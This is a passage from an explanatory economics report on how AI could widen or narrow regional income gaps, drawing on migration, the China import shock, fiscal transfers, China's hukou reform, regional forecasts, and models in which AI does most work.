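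Suppose a cleaner and an engineer in Upland consider moving to Capital. The cleaner would earn $36,000 instead of $30,000 but pay $18,000 in rent instead of $9,000, leaving her $3,000 worse off. The engineer would earn $120,000 instead of $90,000 and pay $30,000 in rent instead of $15,000, leaving him $15,000 better off. He moves and she stays, so Capital's average income rises, Upland's falls, and the gap widens. Ganong and Shoag found that incomes kept converging in places with lighter building rules.

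Housing costs also limit how far a boom spreads. *Local Multipliers, Mobility, and Agglomeration Economies* shows that a new employer creates many other local jobs when workers can easily move in, and hardly any when they cannot. That fits San Francisco, where the AI boom has raised rents much more than employment. If AI instead cut the pay of office workers in expensive cities, rents could eventually fall. Tenants would then recover part of their loss, and some people on low pay could afford to move in.

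Places that lose jobs do not always lose people. Economists learned this from the surge in Chinese imports after 2000, which closed factories in many American towns. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) compared commuting areas that made the same goods as China with areas that did not, and followed individual workers to 2019. The table shows the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in import competition.

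| Change since 2000, relative to less exposed areas | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs, as a share of the 2000 working-age population | −0.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Other jobs, as a share of the 2000 working-age population | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Share of working-age adults with a job | −1.4 | slightly more than −1 |

The factory losses amount to about one manufacturing worker in seven. By 2019 the areas had more than replaced those jobs, mostly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants. Yet a smaller share of adults was working, because the new jobs went to different people. Many of the new workers were Hispanic or foreign-born, and many had been children in 2000. Former factory workers more often stopped working or took lower-paid jobs, and they were less likely than similar people elsewhere to find work in another area.

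*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that income per person in the exposed areas had also not recovered by 2019, nine years after the surge in imports leveled off. If AI-driven robots hit factory regions as hard, the gap could stay wider for decades.

High moving costs may not be the main reason people stay in struggling areas. *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks* (2020) concludes that less skilled workers move less because local slumps hurt them less than they hurt others. When a factory closes, the houses remain, so homes become cheaper, and government benefits replace part of the lost pay. Someone who would struggle to pay rent in Boston may reasonably prefer a poor town with a cheap house.

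### Would displaced graduates move?

Generative AI can do much of the work of graduates in large cities, who have usually been quicker than other workers to leave after a local slump. *Education and Geographical Mobility* attributes this to the right employer being able to raise a graduate's pay enough to justify a long move. A warehouse worker would earn about the same in another state as nearby.

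Many workers exposed to AI also have savings and transferable skills. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) scored occupations by workers' savings, age, transferable skills and the population density where they live. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million were in jobs with above-average capacity to adapt. These workers were most concentrated in hubs such as San Jose and Seattle.

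Another 6.1 million workers, mostly clerks and secretaries, had high exposure and little capacity to adapt. Their share of employment ranges from 2.4 to 6.9 percent across metropolitan areas and is highest in smaller ones, especially college towns and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois. If AI replaced a fifth of them and none found other work, employment would fall by about 0.5 percent in the least affected areas and 1.4 percent in the most affected. This difference of about 0.9 percentage points is close to the lasting loss from Chinese imports. However, many state capitals are not poor, so this would widen the gap between rich and poor regions only somewhat.

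Graduates' mobility may help them less this time. Chinese imports hit certain towns, so a worker could in principle find a similar job elsewhere, but AI can affect the same occupation in every city at once. Moving helps a programmer who loses a job in Seattle only if employers elsewhere are hiring programmers. Manning and colleagues warn that their scores rest mainly on evidence from local job losses and may be a poor guide to a time when many related occupations shrink together.

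The gap also depends on where displaced graduates move. If an engineer leaves a $120,000 job in Capital for a $70,000 job in Upland, average income falls in Capital and rises in Upland, even though she is worse off. If she moves to another expensive city, the gap between rich and poor regions changes little.

### What national governments even out

When people lose their jobs, their taxes fall and their benefits rise, so a national government automatically cushions a local loss. Suppose layoffs cut pay in an American region by $100 million a year. If the workers would have paid $20 million of that in federal taxes and now receive $15 million in benefits, they have $65 million less to spend, and the later rounds of lost spending shrink too. Such payments already narrow the regional gap, according to Department of Commerce figures for 2021, although pandemic aid made that year unusual.

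The American cushion is weaker against lasting losses. Regular unemployment benefits usually end after about six months, but in the areas hit by Chinese imports the share of adults with a job was still lower after 19 years. Local governments also rely on local taxes. Earlier research reviewed by Autor and colleagues found that import competition reduced local tax revenue and public services, which can make a place less attractive to new employers.

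In the European Union, how much of a regional fall in wages households can offset varies by country. Farvaque, Gossé and Jehle (2026), in *Income Smoothing Across EU Regions*, estimate that households offset about 30 percent of such falls between 2000 and 2020, with over 40 percent offset in the euro area and 60 percent in Western Europe. The offset came mainly from public transfers and from income from self-employment and housing. At these rates, a fall in wages worth 5 percent of household income would reduce that income by about 2 percent in Western Europe and 3.5 percent in the EU as a whole. The offset is therefore smaller in the east, where capitals already have a large lead over other regions.

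The EU's regional funds pay for roads, training and research, mainly in regions where output per person is below 75 percent of the EU average. In an earlier seven-year budget they came to €350 billion, a third of all EU spending, according to BSI Economics' *Cohesion policy and regional inequalities in Europe*. That is about €50 billion a year, or less than half a percent of the EU's output. Agnello and Pizzuto (2025), in *Do European Cohesion Policies Mitigate the Impact of Fiscal Consolidation*, studied 162 regions in 12 countries and found that cuts in regional spending raised income inequality, but less where the EU funds were larger. The funds can help a poor region adopt AI over several years, but they would not replace a laid-off clerk's salary, and a rich city that lost office jobs would get little from them.

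China's *hukou*, or household registration, limits migration more directly than high rents do, because it ties public services such as schooling and health care to the place where a person is registered. Nearly 358 million people live away from where they are registered (Bonet 2026, *'Hukou,' the invisible border that follows China's internal migrants*). The government has loosened the system. According to the state news site China.com.cn (2026), holders of a residence permit can use about three-quarters of basic public services, and 97 percent of migrant children in compulsory education have a place that is either in a public school or paid for by the government.

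In June 2026 the government published a plan to separate the remaining services from registration. It gives the cities where migrants live the main responsibility for providing these services and encourages provinces to send those cities more money. Zhang (2026), in *Will reluctance from local government undermine reforms to China’s hukou system?*, questions whether local governments will cooperate.

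If the reform succeeds, more families from provinces such as Gansu could settle in Shanghai, and migration could narrow China's regional gap as it once did in the United States. If it fails, AI could hurt the poorer provinces even when the workers it replaces are on the coast. A migrant who loses a job in Shanghai and cannot get full benefits there may have to go home. Her family in Gansu would lose the money she sent, and the province would have one more person looking for work.

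## Forecasts for whole countries and for AI that does most work

Forecasters disagree about which regions AI will help, although most agree that large, rich cities have the most work exposed to it. Those who assume AI will make exposed workers more productive predict a wider regional gap, while those who assume it will replace these workers predict a narrower one.

New technology can also change which regions are most affected. In 2019 Brookings used trends since 1980 to estimate AI's effects on 800 occupations up to 2030, and warned that rural people faced the most risk because routine tasks were the easiest to automate. Generative AI overturned that forecast within a few years, as AEI's think tank commentary *AI and American Dynamism* points out.

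### Forecasts of a wider gap

*AI will deepen regional inequality* (Oxford Economics, 2026) forecasts that large cities with strong professional services will gain most from AI in the United States, Europe and Asia. Oxford Economics expects industrial and rural areas to gain less because they have fewer skilled workers and less work that AI can help with. The consultancy sells forecasts for 8,000 cities and regions, and its public summary contains no figures.

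An earlier Oxford Economics briefing, *AI may eventually widen the gaps between city economies* (2024), shows the main assumption more clearly. It notes that cities with many highly skilled jobs are the most exposed to AI and suggests that their productivity could rise the most. This is plausible because the advanced internet helped such cities most in the 1990s, but exposure alone does not show that it will happen.

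*Artificial Intelligence and Regional Disparities*, by Casas, Christou and colleagues at the European Commission's research center in Seville, also predicts a wider gap. The economists divided each region's workers by how exposed their jobs are to AI, then simulated its spread in a model where the labor markets of all EU regions adjust to one another. In the simulation, labor markets improved in the more developed regions and worsened or hardly changed in the less developed ones. These results are preliminary. The model improves on exposure maps by letting a change in one region affect others, but it still depends on an assumption about whether exposed workers gain or lose, and a different assumption could reverse the result.

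*Diverging paths* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without a simulation. It sorts EU regions into groups, including high-tech capitals, advanced manufacturing regions and the southern and eastern peripheries. Regions with strong innovation could gain jobs because AI would add to what their firms already do well, while the peripheries could fall further behind.

### Two forecasts that depend on their inputs

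*AI-Driven Spatial Distribution Dynamics* (Kikuchi, 2025) used data from 2000 to 2023 to estimate that AI adoption raised the concentration of business within Tokyo's 23 wards by about 4 to 5 percentage points, and by 8.4 points in IT, finance and professional services. Central wards already had better infrastructure and more skilled workers, so AI's effect is hard to separate from those advantages.

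Kikuchi then simulated 27 scenarios up to 2050 by combining assumptions about population, AI and the economy. The study reports three of them in detail:

| Population and economy | Yearly growth in AI adoption | Productivity boost from AI | Concentration in central Tokyo, 2050 (2023 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few births, little immigration, frequent crises | 2% | 3% | 75.2 |
| Middle path, stable economy | 5% | 8% | 95.8 |
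| More births and immigration, stable economy | 10% | 15% | 118.6 |

Concentration rises only in the last scenario and falls by about 4 percent in the middle one. Population and AI change together, so the three results do not show how much of the difference comes from AI. Like the Beijing study, the forecast compares parts of one city, and Kikuchi notes that it does not fully model effects between regions.

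Inputs matter even more in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, by Ravish Gupta and Saket Kumar. They scored 236 occupations in five American technology regions by how much of the work AI agents could take over:

score = sum over tasks of (importance × AI's ability × how far an agent can work without handing over to a person × local adoption)

Only local adoption differs between regions. Gupta and Kumar assume that it follows an S-shaped curve:

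adoption = L / (1 + e^(−k × (year − midpoint)))

L is the highest level adoption can reach, k is the speed of adoption, and the midpoint is the date when adoption reaches half of L. The table shows their values, the 2027 adoption rates they imply, and the resulting scores for credit analysts, one of the highest-scoring occupations.

| | L | k | Midpoint | Adoption, 2027 | Credit analysts' score, 2027 |
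|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.92 | 0.85 | 2024.25 | 84% | 0.43 |
| Seattle, Austin and Boston | 0.85 | 0.62 | 2025.00 | 66% | 0.34 |
| New York | 0.78 | 0.48 | 2025.75 | 50% | 0.26 |

Gupta and Kumar count an occupation as at moderate risk when its score reaches 0.35. By 2027, 71 percent of occupations reach that score in the Bay Area and none do in the other four regions. The contrast looks dramatic partly because Seattle's credit analysts, at 0.34, are just below the threshold.

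Gupta and Kumar call the ranking of regions robust because it held when they made adoption slower or faster everywhere. But in every version they assumed that adoption would start earliest, grow fastest and reach the highest ceiling in the Bay Area, so it had to come first. The share of its occupations at risk in 2027 ranged from 2.5 to 87.3 percent, depending on the assumed speed of adoption. The slowest speed they tried for the Bay Area, 0.40, was still above the 0.25 they estimated from company surveys and the 0.13 from job ads, though neither source measures the use of agents directly.

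The scores did not predict which occupations lost jobs between 2023 and 2024. In early 2025, finance employment was 6.1 percent lower than a year earlier in the Bay Area, 1.4 percent lower in Seattle and 1.8 percent lower in Boston. That fits the forecast, but finance jobs grew by 4.3 percent in Austin, and the Bay Area was also losing technology jobs for other reasons.

The forecast covers only five areas, all of them rich, so it is little help in predicting what will happen to poorer regions. For the Bay Area, Gupta and Kumar assume that 10 to 30 percent of the 580,000 workers in at-risk office jobs lose their positions, and that new kinds of work replace 50 to 80 percent of those positions. By this rough estimate, the net loss would be 12,000 to 87,000 jobs, or about 0.5 to 3.6 percent of the area's employment. If adoption elsewhere lagged by a few years, the Bay Area's lead would shrink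 for a time.

### Forecasts of a narrower gap

Spatial models that predict a narrower regional gap seem to be rare. The forecasts that come closest mostly predict that rich places will lose office jobs, and some predict that midsize cities will gain.

Abrahams and Levy (2024), in *Could Savannah be the Next San Jose?*, estimate how large language models could shift demand for labor between American cities. Some once-struggling midsize cities in the Midwest, Mid-Atlantic and South, such as Chattanooga, Tennessee, could be among those that gain, according to the New York Times' *How A.I. Could Reshape the Economic Geography of America* (2024). These cities have educated workers, affordable housing and mostly jobs that AI is less likely to disrupt. Rural areas with few graduates would benefit less, so the forecast is mainly of midsize cities catching up with the largest ones. Goff, in *Cities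 sell knowledge AI sells it*, likewise expects big cities' advantage to shrink by 2035.

Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, estimates in *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026) that American regions could lose 9.3 million jobs to AI within two to five years. Washington, D.C., would lose the largest share of its jobs, 11.3 percent, and Massachusetts, Virginia and Maryland would also be among the hardest hit. Silicon Valley would lose the most of any major metropolitan area. Wyoming, Mississippi and Louisiana would lose the smallest shares. The average loss across industries is about 6 percent, so if pay fell in line with jobs, pay in Washington, D.C., would fall by 5 to 6 percent relative to the country.

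Several choices push this result toward large losses in rich places. Digital Planet started from what people ask Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do, and assumed that AI had already automated a quarter of the most vulnerable tasks. It then moved every task the same distance along an S-shaped curve, so a task that is 1 percent automated becomes 60 percent automated, and one at 10 percent reaches 94 percent. That distance doesn't correspond to a fixed number of years, so "two to five years" is a judgment. Digital Planet also reduced its estimated losses in physical jobs. Its range of 2.7 to 19.5 million lost jobs reflects different assumptions about adoption, and every scenario leaves out jobs that AI creates.

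The gap could also narrow because poorer regions gain. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI reduces wage inequality across the country by making tasks simpler. Applying this result to regions is an inference, and it would hold only if employers in poorer regions offered people the simplified work.

Some evidence from China supports this view. *AI and robotics as drivers of China's urban innovation* (2026) found that AI and robots increased innovation in 270 cities between 2009 and 2019, especially in cities that were not ahead of the technological frontier. However, Li and Hao found no increase in patents in China's western provinces, and more innovation does not necessarily raise local incomes.

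### When AI can do most office work

All of these forecasts assume that people still do most of the work. Suppose instead that AI took over 90 percent of office work, and that robots later took over 90 percent of everything else. In the earlier example, half of the city's jobs and a fifth of the rural region's are in offices. If every job in a region paid the same, displaced workers found no other work and pay in the remaining jobs did not change, pay per person would be:

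| | City | Rural region | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 130 | 100 | 1.30 |
| AI does 90% of office work | 71.5 | 82 | 0.87 |
| Robots also do 90% of other work | 13 | 10 | 1.30 |

The rural region would be ahead after the first change, and the city would regain its lead after the second, when pay mattered much less. In practice, many displaced office workers would look for jobs as drivers, carers or electricians, which would hold down pay in those jobs everywhere. But a region whose work was hard to automate could do well for years.

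Wang and Wong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, model the whole United States economy with AI that learns from workers and makes them more productive, but replaces them if they and their employers cannot agree on new terms. They estimate that productivity triples and employment falls by 23 percent, with half of the fall in the first five years. If productivity means output per worker, total output would be about 2.3 times as large (3 × 0.77), more than enough to make up for the lost pay. Each region's income would depend on how much of the extra output went to its residents. The results are sensitive to the model's assumptions, and AI could also increase employment in the long run under the model.

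### When labor earns little of the income

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. Restrepo, who also worked on the study of American robots, is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He divides work into "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality, which need not. AI eventually does all of the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. If all work is of this kind, output becomes:

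output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)

A is the output from one unit of computing power. A worker earns A times the number of units needed to do the same job. For example, if replacing an accountant takes 10 units and each unit produces $3,000 a year, the accountant earns $30,000. With 90 units per worker, output per worker is $300,000 and labor gets 10 percent of it. With 990 units, output is $3 million and labor gets 1 percent, but the accountant still earns $30,000.

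Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of how long this might take. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all computers together perform about 10²¹. The world's 8 billion brains would then have 80,000 to 8 million times the combined computing power of today's computers. Computing power grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and the early 2020s. At that pace, computers would match all human brains combined in roughly 25 to 40 years. Faster construction of data centers, or AI that needed less computing for each task, could shorten this considerably.

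The model has no regions, but one can infer from it that wages would become more equal across regions. If computing costs about the same across a country, a worker's pay would depend on the cost of replacing them with computing, not on how many firms and colleagues are nearby, and the big-city wage premium would mostly disappear. But regional incomes could become more unequal, because most income would go to people who own computers, companies, land and energy.

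Suppose income in the toy country averages $100,000 per person. Of this, $10,000 comes from work, $80,000 from AI and other capital, and $10,000 from land and energy. Most owners of capital live in the Capital region, while Upland has the best energy sources.

| Income per person | Capital | Midland | Upland | Capital ÷ Upland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1.0 |
| AI and other capital | $144,000 | $64,000 | $32,000 | 4.5 |
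| Land and energy | $9,000 | $3,000 | $18,000 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **$163,000** | **$77,000** | **$60,000** | **2.7** |
| Total if half of all income except pay is taxed and shared equally | $131,500 | $88,500 | $80,000 | 1.6 |
| Total if everyone owns the same amount of capital, without the tax | $99,000 | $93,000 | $108,000 | 0.9 |

Without the tax, the ratio of Capital's income to Upland's rises from about 1.6 before AI to 2.7, even though pay is the same everywhere. The tax brings the ratio back to about 1.6. With equal ownership, Upland becomes the richest region. Regional gaps would therefore depend much more on where the owners of AI companies live now if labor earned little.

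Energy and land could help some poor regions catch up. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, that scarce materials, space and energy could still limit growth. If so, the owners of these resources could charge more as the economy grew, and windy, sunny or mineral-rich regions might prosper. But residents would benefit only if they or their government owned the resources or taxed them. Alaska, for example, pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In the example of Capital and Upland, Upland would need almost seven times as much income from land and energy to catch up.

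If pay no longer depended on location, many people might also move to places with cheaper housing, better weather or family nearby, and rents in expensive business centers could fall. Restrepo thinks people may keep jobs in hospitality, live performance and entertainment. Many of those jobs would probably be near wealthy owners who could pay for them, which could help rich regions keep their residents. But these jobs could never pay more than it would cost to have AI do the same work.

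The speed of automation would matter too. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects AI to take over tasks gradually, giving workers time to switch to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, whole tasks could be automated at once, and pay could drop suddenly for the people who did them. A region that relied on one such occupation might recover as slowly as the factory towns hit by Chinese imports.

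Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AI, because some of them could otherwise set up an AI-free zone and produce as they used to. But he notes that this argument weakens if they also need scarce land and energy, since they would have to compete with AI companies for both. Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain from here on, because today's economy is already partly automated and wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. Even if total pay rose, regions whose workers have the wrong mix of skills could lose.

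Poorer regions would therefore depend heavily on public transfers. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Equal payments to everyone would narrow the regional gap because they are larger relative to a poor region's income. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, which might let them block such payments. If a country rented its AI from foreign companies, much of the income from AI would go to owners abroad, whom its government could not easily tax.
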